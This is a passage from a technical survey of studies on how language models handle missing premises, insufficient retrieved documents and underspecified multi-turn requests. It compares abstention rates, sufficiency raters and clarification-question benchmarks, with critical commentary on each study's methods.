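Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models handle missing premises worse than other models. Most of their table supports this, but OpenAI's o1 abstained more often than any other model in it. Models from different companies also differ in many ways besides reasoning, so comparing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. The two versions of Qwen2.5-32B are a better comparison because they share a base model. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output wrote about ten times as much on the incomplete problems as the other version and abstained a little over half as often.

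In one of the school problems with a premise removed, Kyle pays $19.50 for last year's best-selling book, and the model must find the original price. GPT-4o explained that it needed the discount and offered to calculate the price if the user supplied it. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote, early in its reasoning, that the price was impossible to determine without a discount. It then continued for dozens of paragraphs, considering whether sales tax was involved, whether the question was a trick, and whether an earlier part of the problem was missing. It finally assumed a 25% discount and answered $26.

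The final reply did mention that the 25% discount was an assumption, describing it as common in such cases. The model may have chosen 25% because it is an ordinary discount, but GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the model may instead have memorized the deleted sentence. Any test that edits well-known problems has this weakness, which tests that use invented languages avoid.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

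DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about Kyle's book was typical. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to search each step of the reasoning for doubts about whether the problem had an answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained such a doubt on 95.5% of the incomplete school problems, on average by the second paragraph, yet the model abstained on only 16.5%. The reasoning of another model, S1.1-32B, contained a doubt on every one of these problems, and that model abstained on 16.0%.

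A passing doubt is weak evidence that a model has recognized that information is missing. Reasoning models often question themselves, and may write "maybe I'm missing something" even when a problem can be answered. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, in which a language model judged whether the reasoning as a whole identified the missing information. They checked its judgements against human ones. Their questions included the problems from Fan and colleagues as well as questions on history, science and medicine.

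Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified the gap in 52.9% of the incomplete questions and abstained on 21.1%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output identified it in 45.3% and abstained on 18.6%. Both models missed the gap about half the time, and when they found it, they still answered in about 60% of cases.

These abstention rates may be too low because of how the studies score formulas. In another problem from Gu and colleagues, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself. The question is how many slices are left, but the problem doesn't state how many the pizza had. If it had N, the number left is 5N/12 − 2, which is 3 for a pizza of 12 slices and 8 for a pizza of 24. Like "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs", this formula is the most specific answer the problem supports. But the grading instructions that Gu and colleagues used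 in training count "a number or formula with variables" as a failure to abstain, and they match the instructions that Fan and colleagues used for their formulas and absurd problems.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, give credit for such replies. They wrote 274 problems with missing or altered premises and scored each reply on this scale:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
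| Definite answer based on an invented detail, without saying so | 0 |
| Definite answer that states its assumption | 25 |
| Statement that the problem lacks information | 50 |
| Formula in terms of the unknown quantity | 75 |
| Request for the missing detail | 100 |

One problem concerns a contest with ten questions, in which correct answers add points and wrong answers subtract them. Olivia answered every question and scored 29. The original problem specified 5 points for a correct answer and 2 off for a wrong one, so she got seven right. The rewritten problem leaves out the point values, so other answers are also possible. For example, if the contest gave 4 points for a correct answer and took off 7 for a wrong one, she would have got nine right. Tong and colleagues describe a reply in which a model invented its own point values and gave a single number.

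GPT-5 had the highest average score, 20.07. The other ten model settings, which included DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen, scored between 4.11 and 12.32. Abstaining, which here includes replying with a formula or a clarification request, earns at least 50 points, so GPT-5 abstained on at most 40% of the problems and gave a definite answer to the rest. None of the other settings abstained on more than 25%.

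GPT-5 also scored the replies, including its own, but human experts agreed with about 98% of a sample of its scores. A bigger weakness is that some of the altered problems are arguably still answerable. In one, an operation that adds up a number's factors is defined only for whole numbers below 10, but the question requires applying it to 11. Tong and colleagues treat this as unanswerable, but many people would assume that the limit was a mistake and apply the operation anyway, much as Joren and colleagues ignored the possibility that Ali was on holiday from Texas.

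These mathematics results may also be out of date. GPT-5 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, and the models that Fan and colleagues tested are even older. Sadi and colleagues tested more recent models, but only open-weight ones with little or no reasoning.

### Putting the detail back

Researchers can also start with an incomplete problem and add something to it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem that involves a number of items but omits their price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it could not determine the total in dollars. When the question began by supposing that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

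The paper counts the second reply as a failure because the price is made up. This seems harsh, since the user supplied the price and $42 follows from it. Models made a clearer error on some questions about written passages, where they attributed to the passage a figure that appeared only in the question. Still, the two replies about Jones show that the model could detect a missing price but did not flag the made-up one that replaced it.

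*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a reasoning model on a problem that was missing the sentence giving an initial rate. The model then abstained more often on other unanswerable problems. Training on the same problem with that sentence restored and every other word unchanged did not produce this gain, so the missing information must have caused it.

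## Experiments with incomplete supplied documents

A complete question can still have no supported answer if the document containing the answer is missing. For example, someone might ask a shop's chatbot how many days they have to return a coat. The answer is in the returns policy, but the chatbot's search may have fetched the delivery page instead.

Such chatbots typically use retrieval-augmented generation. The system splits a collection of documents into passages and adds the few that best match the question to the model's context. As Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, the search always returns its closest matches, even if nothing in the collection contains the answer.

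Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, separated failures of retrieval from failures of reading, using 1,452 questions about charts, tables and page layouts in PDF files. People had marked the pages that held each answer. The table shows accuracy, with half credit for partly correct answers:

| Model | No document | Three retrieved pages | The marked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 72.5% | 80.2% |
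| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 74.9% | 81.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 fell 25 points short of a perfect score when given retrieved pages and 18 points short when given the marked pages, so it lost more points to misreading than to poor retrieval. The chart questions come from one-page documents, where retrieval cannot fail, so retrieval probably matters more in long documents.

### Rating contexts automatically

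Few datasets label whether the context is sufficient to answer each question, so Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater that prompts a language model with the question and the passages. The model lists the smaller questions it would have to settle, works through them, and then labels the context sufficient or insufficient.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as the rater, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases when the prompt included a worked example, and on 87% without one. Searching the passages for the known correct answer, which a working chatbot could not do, matched the human labels 81% of the time. With so few cases, the rater's true accuracy with the example could be from about 87% to 96%.

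They then applied it to three public datasets, cutting each context to 6,000 tokens:

| Dataset | Questions | Source of the context | Rated insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (facts that may change) | 452 | Web pages chosen by people | 23% |
| MuSiQue (two to four linked facts) | 500 | 20 passages supplied with each question | 55% |
| HotpotQA (one or more linked facts) | 500 | Five passages found by a search of Wikipedia | About 56% |

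### What the models did

The clearest results come from the 115 human-labeled cases, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without. The models were prompted to answer only from the search results.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
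| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All five models abstained far more often when the context was insufficient, but they still answered 27% to 50% of those questions. GPT-4o got 40% of these answers wrong, and the other models got 71% to 81% wrong.

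These rates depend heavily on the test. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) introduced flaws such as contradictions and missing facts into questions and passages, and gave models a list of codes for refusing. GPT-4o answered 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it should have answered.

### Poor documents compared with no documents

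Joren and colleagues also asked the questions without any documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added context may make a model more confident. However, these figures include questions whose documents contained the answer, and retrieval is meant to reduce abstention on those.

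According to Rashtchian and Juan, Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. Harder questions may explain some of the difference, since the 10.2% covers a whole dataset and the 66.1% covers only the questions with insufficient context.

*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) avoided this problem by asking each question with and without a page. It asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which disease a drug treats, offering five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". Pages that discussed the drug but not the disease made the models choose that option 28.5 percentage points more often than no page did. Pages that named only the broader family of the disease raised the rate by just 14.7 points. Such a page might say that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia when the answer is one specific form, familial hyperlipidemia.

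To check that the family name was responsible, they edited pages that did name the exact disease. When they replaced the disease with its family, abstention was 17.4 points lower and wrong answers were 5.1 points higher than when they deleted the sentence. A passage that nearly answers the question therefore seems more likely to prompt a guess than one that contains nothing useful.

The multiple-choice format probably contributed, because "hyperlipidemia" was not an option. When Rayeed and colleagues removed the options, between 17.5% and 45.0% of the replies to these pages, depending on the model, gave the family itself, which is the most specific answer the pages support.

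*MuninAI* (2026) also found that models abstained more often with documents than without them. Qwen3.6 abstained on 75% of questions when given five retrieved abstracts and on 23% when given none. Qwen3.8 abstained on 50% and 4%, respectively. When the search missed the relevant paper, these models tended to treat the information as unavailable, even when they might have been able to answer from memory. Retrieval therefore does not always reduce abstention, and the drop that Joren and colleagues measured may not occur with other models or prompts.

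### Models from 2026

The models that Joren and colleagues tested all date from 2024. More recent ones can make very few mistakes when the supplied text is short and complete. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, tested eleven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, on questions about financial regulation, mostly Mexican. A search returned a set of passages for each of 135 questions, but 35 of these sets (26%) lacked some or all of the necessary facts. Every model correctly answered at least 95 of the 98 questions with complete evidence. Ten of them also answered the same questions without passages and got between 16 and 36 right.

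These near-perfect scores may be slightly inflated. AI agents decided which evidence was complete, and they could see which questions earlier models had failed. This may have made them more likely to judge the evidence for those questions incomplete.

Incomplete evidence still caused trouble. Hu and colleagues classified 314 replies to the 35 incomplete cases, from nine models that did not include Fable 5:

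| Reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Claimed that the passages supported an answer they did not contain | 38% |
| Gave a correct answer from memory | 29% |
| Gave a wrong answer from memory | 25% |
| Abstained | 9% |

The prompt required the models to always answer, which helps explain why so few abstained, but not why they attributed their answers to the passages. An AI system assigned these labels, and no person has checked them.

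Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial products on a collection of 1,000 documents. The collection lacked the answers to 18 of their questions, and they asked each of these three times. Google's product (Gemini 3 Flash) answered 98.1% of the time, OpenAI's (GPT-5.4) 22.2%, and CustomGPT.ai's (Claude Sonnet 4.6) 16.7%. Only Google's and OpenAI's products had instructions to decline when the documents lacked an answer.

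Of the 53 answers from Google's product, 33 were correct but unsupported by the documents. CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and colleagues. Eighteen questions are too few to show whether the two lower rates differ, but the gap between them and Google's rate is far too large to be due to chance. All three products used little or no reasoning.

### Correct answers from insufficient context

On the three public datasets, the models that Joren and colleagues tested were often right even when the rater called the context insufficient:

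| Model | FreshQA: sufficient | FreshQA: insufficient | MuSiQue: sufficient | MuSiQue: insufficient | HotpotQA: sufficient | HotpotQA: insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% | 41.2% | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 44.1% | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 33.3% | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% | 6.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

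Joren and colleagues summarize the rate of correct answers with insufficient context as 35% to 62%, although the detailed figures for the three larger models run from 33% to 61%. They read examples to find out why the rate was so high. Some answers are easy to guess, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, or which of two bands has more members. In other cases the passages contained part of the answer and the model filled in the rest from its training, as it could with the actress in *Claudine's Return*. A model can also guess what an ambiguous question means, or may have learned the whole answer in training.

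They believe that memory accounts for most of these answers, but they did not count how often each explanation applied. Memory of the whole answer cannot explain all of them, because the pattern remained after they excluded questions that a model had answered correctly without documents.

Mistakes by the rater are another explanation, and they may matter more than its 93% accuracy suggests. The MuSiQue questions come from a subset that is meant to be answerable from the supplied passages, yet the rater labeled 55% of the contexts insufficient. Cutting the contexts to 6,000 tokens doesn't explain this, since a limit of 10,000 made almost no difference. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the same kind of rating task, with the supporting passages removed from some contexts and left in others. GPT-4o's labels were right for 84% of HotpotQA cases but only 65%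 of MuSiQue cases. Some of the correct answers on MuSiQue may therefore have been fully supported by their contexts.

In these results, abstaining whenever a rater labels the context "insufficient" would discard about half of GPT-4o's correct answers on HotpotQA. For every 100 questions, the model gave about 32 correct answers with sufficient context and 33 without it. Losing that many correct answers would be a serious drawback in a quiz, but it may be acceptable when a wrong answer could do harm or when users need to trace every answer to a document.

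### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues propose a compromise in which a system can answer despite insufficient context if the model seems likely to be right:

1. A separate model, FLAMe, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. It reads the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and accepts it if any one chunk is sufficient.
2. The answering model estimates its own confidence. Gemini and GPT-4o state a probability for each of their two likeliest answers. Gemma produces 20 answers and then judges repeatedly whether they are correct.
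3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, combines the label and the confidence into a predicted risk that the answer is wrong. Its weights come from questions with known answers.
4. The system answers if the predicted risk is below a cutoff and abstains otherwise. The developer sets the cutoff to get the desired coverage.

Adding the label increased the percentage of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain exceeded 10% for Gemma when it answered only its safest questions, and exceeded 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue because the label's weight in the regression was zero.

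The method could miss evidence that is spread across chunks, since no single chunk would then be sufficient. Like conformal abstention, it also counts lucky guesses as successes.

Joren and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or further training, on two small models. They used 2,000 questions per dataset, and in one version changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 questions whose context the rater had called insufficient. On MuSiQue, the results were:

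| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers only | 29.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with "I don't know" | 25.0% | 36.2% | 38.8% |
| Mistral 7B, no extra training | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B, correct answers only | 31.4% | 68.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, with "I don't know" | 23.0% | 74.8% | 2.2% |

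Both models abstained more when their training included "I don't know" than when it used only correct answers, but less than they had before any extra training. Compared with before the extra training, Llama gave more correct answers, whereas Mistral gave fewer. In their conference slides, Joren and colleagues call this approach "Not a good solution". The experiment was small, the training was uneven, and results differed quite a lot between saved versions of the same model.

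### Naming the missing information

The label "insufficient" alone doesn't indicate what a system should search for next, and a model may label the same passage differently from one run to the next. Jain and Garimella give the example of a question about how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the passage, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million because of the tour. A model labeled this sufficient in one run but insufficient in another, on the grounds that the figure might include other income.

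Their method, published in December 2025, asks for the gap first and then checks it:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, states what information is missing. It does this five times, with some randomness.
2. The system picks the statement that is most similar in meaning to the others.
3. GPT-4o checks whether the passages really lack that information.
4. If GPT-4o finds the information, the system labels the context sufficient. Otherwise it labels it insufficient.

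This was more accurate than the prompt from Joren and colleagues on nine of eleven datasets. Accuracy rose from 64% to 79% on questions about BBC news articles and from 65% to 72% on MuSiQue, but only from 84% to 85% on HotpotQA. Accuracy fell from 83% to 69.5% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and from 78% to 58% on FaithEval, in which the sentence containing the answer is deleted.

Some of these failures come from inferring too much from the passage. For a question about who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria, the method accepted a passage that listed only the companies running the trains. Other failures are debatable. One question asks what teachers are at high risk of, and FaithEval had deleted a sentence about burnout from the passage. The method accepted "occupational stress", which the passage still described as a hazard of the job, and the dataset counted this as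 an error.

When Jain and Garimella told the checker to require explicit statements, accuracy rose to 84% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90% on FaithEval. But the part of FaithEval they used contains only insufficient contexts, so a checker that rejected every context would score 100% on it. They introduced the stricter setting after examining the errors. A developer would have to choose between the two settings for each use.

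### Where automatic checks fail

A checker can score well without judging whether the context is sufficient. Chen, Hua and Xiao paired sufficient and insufficient versions of the same material and measured how often a method ranked the sufficient version higher, where 50% is chance. On SQuAD 2.0, a method that counted the words shared by the question and the passage scored 99.3% when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 57.3% when people had written those questions to fit it.

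They also ran the prompt from Joren and colleagues on GPT-6 Luna, which averaged 78.4% across six datasets. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier 93%, because the prompt gives only a yes or no, and giving two versions the same label counts as half right. The lowest score, 67.6%, was on invented news stories from which the dataset's makers had deleted a needed article. Methods based on a small model's confidence in its own answer scored no higher than about 52% on these stories, because its confidence stayed high when the evidence was missing.

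A sufficiency check cannot detect a false document. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and counted abstention as the only correct reply. Small models instructed to abstain handled missing passages better than altered ones. But an altered passage still counts as sufficient context, and a model could detect the change only from memory or another source.

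Even a fairly good checker may improve a whole system only modestly. Chen, Hua and Xiao told twelve small models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but on average the models still answered 63.6% of those questions. They then used their own checker, RINSE, which had averaged 83.7% on the paired test, to decide whether to call the model. This cut the rate to 51.1%, but it reduced the share of answerable questions that received an answer from 86.1% to 78.3%.

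## Studies of users who leave details out

In the experiments so far, each model replied once and nobody supplied the missing detail afterwards. In a conversation, people can add it later. If a model answers "100 mg" and the owner then mentions that her dog weighs 10 kg, the model can correct the dose to 50 mg. Leaving out a detail at first may therefore do little harm if the model asks for it or revises its answer once the user supplies it.

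Researchers usually study conversations in which users leave details out by simulating the user with a second language model, which has the whole request and reveals it gradually. This lets them run thousands of comparable conversations, but a simulated user follows its script more patiently than most people would.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into short pieces. One was a school mathematics problem about Jay, who needs 60 snowballs. He can build 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds, one message at a time, that his opponent is his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he needs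 60, and that some melt. A model that answers just before the last message will probably answer 3 hours.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece of the instructions per message, choosing whichever best fit the model's last reply. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or when no pieces were left. The models received no warning that the instructions would be incomplete.

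Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, with ten conversations for each instruction. They also gave each model the original instruction in one message and, separately, all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message. Gemini 2.5 Pro had these scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
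| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries of documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across the models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces, so a score of 80 would become about 49. With the bulleted list, scores averaged 95% of those for the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

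Spreading a task over several messages doesn't always worsen a model's performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about equally well whether they received it all at once or two sentences at a time. A model can largely translate one sentence without knowing the next, so it already has the context it needs.

Most of the drop came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Good runs scored only 16% lower than with the complete instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model that failed in one conversation could often complete the same task in another.

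The scoring favored the gradual conversations. As Laban and colleagues point out in the 2026 conference version, each conversation received the score of its best answer, so a model could make several attempts, rather than the one it had with a complete instruction. But the simulated user made asking questions less useful than it might be with a cooperative person, because a model that asked for three details at once got at most one in reply.

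### Early answers that persist

Laban and colleagues blame the drop partly on models that answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on that first answer. On four of the six tasks, models usually attempted an answer straight after the first message. The timing varied enough to compare only on the Python and mathematics tasks, where the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

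This comparison is weaker than it looks. Nobody controlled when the models answered, so early attempts may have been more common on harder instructions. The way conversations ended could also have produced part of the pattern. A correct answer ended the conversation immediately, so if timing was measured relative to the conversation's actual length, every successful first attempt would count as late.

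Better evidence comes from a test in which the user's final message repeated all the pieces. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, up from 59.1 without the repetition. The model scored 90.9 when the same list opened a new conversation. Both times, one message contained every detail, so something about the earlier exchange was lowering the model's score.

Even fully correct Python functions were longer when the details came gradually over a conversation, averaging 850 characters compared with 668 after a complete instruction. Models may have been patching their first attempt instead of starting again.

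Models may also overlook details from the middle of a conversation. On the summary task, the user supplied new documents in each message. In summaries written after the eighth message, 20% of citations were to documents from that message, compared with 8% each to documents from the second and third messages. An early assumption or a forgotten detail could produce the same wrong answer, so the overall drop doesn't show how much each contributes.

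An early answer isn't always careless. When the user has asked only how long Jay needs, any number is a guess. After the fourth message, "3 hours" follows from what the user has said, assuming the user has mentioned everything relevant. This is a version of Reiter's closed-world assumption, which people often make. It would be a clearer mistake for the model to keep some part of "3 hours" after the user says that the snowballs melt.

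### Results for newer models

The 15 models that Laban and colleagues tested are now old. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the six tasks with newer models, and the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks.

The improvement may be smaller than those two figures suggest. The Decoder says the new comparison is between gradual messages and the bulleted list, whereas the original 39% drop was relative to the original instruction. Relative to the bulleted list, the older models' drop would have been about 36%.

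*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold off answering while parts of the instruction were missing, and to respond to the last message as it would have responded to the complete instruction. The model's score on conversations that revealed the instruction gradually rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. It learned only from its own answers, so it must already have been able to solve many of the tasks it had been failing.

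Kamiński and colleagues found less harm from early answers. They ran 423 gradual conversations with each of four newer open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Without special instructions, the models answered before they had enough information in at least 92% of conversations. They still finished with a correct answer in 51% to 81%, depending on the model.

In further runs, the models received a prompt to ask a question at selected moments but sometimes answered too early anyway. Conversations with these early answers ended correctly about as often as the others (within 4 percentage points), because the models revised their answers when the remaining details arrived. These models may be better at abandoning a first answer than those Laban and colleagues tested, but the tasks and scoring also differed, so the two studies don't establish that models have improved at this.

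### Noticing, asking and using the reply

To recover a missing detail, a model has to notice that it needs one, ask a question that gets the user to provide it, and then use the reply. A low score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of these steps failed.

Kamiński and colleagues separated noticing a missing detail from the other skills involved by having a program decide when the model should ask. The program tracked which details the user had revealed and made the model ask a question whenever a necessary one was missing. This perfect timing did not help Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded in 72% of conversations with the program and 76% without it. The other three models gained between 5 and 15 points. A signal from a model's hidden states can time the questions nearly as well as the program.

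Their simulated user revealed the next detail on the list even if a model's question was vague, so most of the remaining failures seem to come from how the models used the replies. A real person might instead ask what the model meant.

The choice of question matters more when a task has many gaps. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies this in 700 software tasks with incomplete descriptions. It estimates the value of each category of information with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much a category improves the result when added to different combinations of the others. It also examines which questions users can answer. Someone who reports a bug may know what they clicked but not which file contains the fault, so asking them about the file would be useless even though that information is missing.

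Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested more capable models on larger projects. They adapted 100 software jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, choosing jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. Each test ran in two stages:

1. A coding agent received the client's incomplete request and questioned a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the full requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna, in a separate role as supervisor, also checked the client's replies for accuracy before the agent saw them.
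2. When the agent had finished asking, the program made two copies of the conversation. One copy built the software without further help. The other answered questions about what the client wanted.

Because the copies were separate, the questions about the requirements could not give the builder any hints.

Every agent had instructions to ask about critical details, so the study did not test whether agents notice missing details unprompted. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, scoring 87.5% on the questions about the requirements and producing software that passed every test on 67 of the 100 projects. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and completed 63 projects, while the weakest model completed 39.

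A score of 87.5% can still leave many projects with a misunderstanding. With about five questions per project, an agent with an independent 87.5% chance of understanding each requirement would understand all five only 51% of the time. GPT-6 Astra completed more than 51% of its projects, so its misunderstandings were probably concentrated in certain projects, or some of its incomplete answers did no harm. Some failures may also have been ordinary programming mistakes.

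Models that understood more requirements also completed more projects, with a correlation of 0.89 across the nine models. This doesn't show that better questions led to better software, since a stronger model will tend to be better at both. An agent can also lose points for understanding either because it never asked about a requirement or because it misread the client's reply, and the score doesn't separate the two.

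### Ambiguous questions about documents

A model can also fail to ask because it already has a document that seems to answer the question. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days on online orders and 14 days on in-store purchases, and a customer asks how long they have to return a coat without saying where they bought it. If the model answers "30 days", the answer would pass a check against the returns policy, but it would be wrong if the customer bought the coat in store.

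This kind of question caused difficulty in SemEval-2026 Task 8, a competition for systems that answer the last question in a conversation using supplied passages. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won this part of the competition against 25 other teams. The system collected replies from seven language models and used GPT-4o-mini to pick the one most faithful to the passages.

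The winning system scored 0.79 out of 1 on answerable questions and 0.37 on the 78 underspecified ones. GLM-4.6 alone scored slightly higher on the underspecified questions, at 0.38. Bondarenko and colleagues explain that GPT-4o-mini, the judge, sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification. Judging answers only by their faithfulness to the passages gives little reason to prefer the request.

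Showing the models examples helped a little. GLM-4.6 scored 0.34 on underspecified questions with a detailed prompt about staying close to the passages and acknowledging when the passages lacked the answer, and 0.38 with a simpler prompt and four worked examples. Most of the gap in scores between answerable and underspecified questions remained.

Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which combined similarity to a reference reply, a language model's rating and faithfulness to the passages. A sensible clarification request could score low because it uses different words from the reference and makes no claims that a passage could support. The scores therefore don't measure the rate of unsupported answers.

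Unanswerable questions were much easier in this competition, but artificially so, because the organizers supplied no passages with any of the 97. Bondarenko and colleagues' system could detect the empty context and reply "I don't have an answer." An ordinary search system would have given it irrelevant passages instead.

### Underspecification in 369,837 questions

The simulations control what the user leaves out. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a link between the wording of existing questions and GPT-4o's errors on them. The questions came from 13 public test collections, such as TriviaQA and HotpotQA, so they are not a record of what people ask chatbots, although Sadi and colleagues cite the analysis as covering real queries.

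GPT-4o also labeled the questions. It marked questions as lacking specificity if they omitted a necessary time, place or name, had several plausible readings, or set a task with no clear scope, as in "Tell me about Tesla." About 18% received this label.

Watson and colleagues then measured errors as follows:

1. GPT-4o reworded each question, and a similarity check kept six versions with nearly the same meaning.
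2. GPT-4o answered all six.
3. A language model judged each answer, and a formula combined its verdict with two measures of matching words.
4. The question counted as "safe" if none of the six answers was a hallucination by this formula, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were.

The judge's verdict alone determined whether an answer counted as a "hallucination". The verdict contributed either 0.6 or 0 to the score, the two word-matching measures contributed at most 0.4 together, and the cutoff was 0.5. The scoring had no separate category for a clarification request or "I don't know", and it did not account for how confident an answer sounded.

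Watson and colleagues found that questions that lacked specificity had 2.4 times the odds of falling into a riskier category. This figure adjusts for other features of the wording but not for the collection a question came from. When they compared questions with similar wording features from similar collections, those that lacked specificity were still about 20 percentage points more likely to be risky.

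The association is large, but it doesn't establish that the missing details caused the errors. Vague questions may also concern more obscure facts, and the comparison did not measure obscurity. GPT-4o both labeled and answered the questions, so a question that confused it could easily be labeled as missing details and answered wrongly. Watson and colleagues warn against reading the correlations as evidence of causation.

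Each SQuAD question was written to accompany a passage, but in one of the settings GPT-4o had to answer without it. A question that was clear beside its passage can become vague on its own, and the context no longer contains the answer. An error may therefore come from the missing passage rather than from anything the question's writer left out.

The automatic labels were probably noisy as well. GPT-4o's instructions for labeling a related feature, words with more than one meaning, included "What is the weather like in Java?" as an example of an ambiguous question, because Java could be an island or a programming language, although a question about weather is almost certainly about the island.

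Sadi and colleagues ran a paired experiment, which avoids most of these problems. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on 33.7% of the reduced questions, and the remaining answers contained more errors than answers to the full versions. This makes a causal reading of the larger study more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the 20-point difference is causal.

### Real requests

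Records of real conversations support the simulations' assumption that people often start with an incomplete request. Laban and colleagues cite a 2024 study of public chat logs by Herlihy and colleagues, who found minor and severe omissions in equal proportions. In the conversations behind the Upwork projects, some software requirements were also missing from the first request and came up only later, although those clients were writing to human freelancers.

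In the Upwork conversations where clients added requirements later, an average of 69% of those additions came in the first quarter of the period between the first and last messages, whereas Laban and colleagues' simulated user spread the details over the whole conversation. Their smaller test suggests that the difference in timing matters less than one might expect. With 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable as soon as the information was split over two messages, and splitting it further made little difference.

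The records do not show how large the loss is for real users. Laban suspects that it is larger than in the simulations, because people change their minds partway through. It could also be smaller, because a person can supply two details at once, object to a wrong assumption or start a new chat. For example, an owner who reads "100 mg for a 20 kg dog" may well notice that the weight is wrong.

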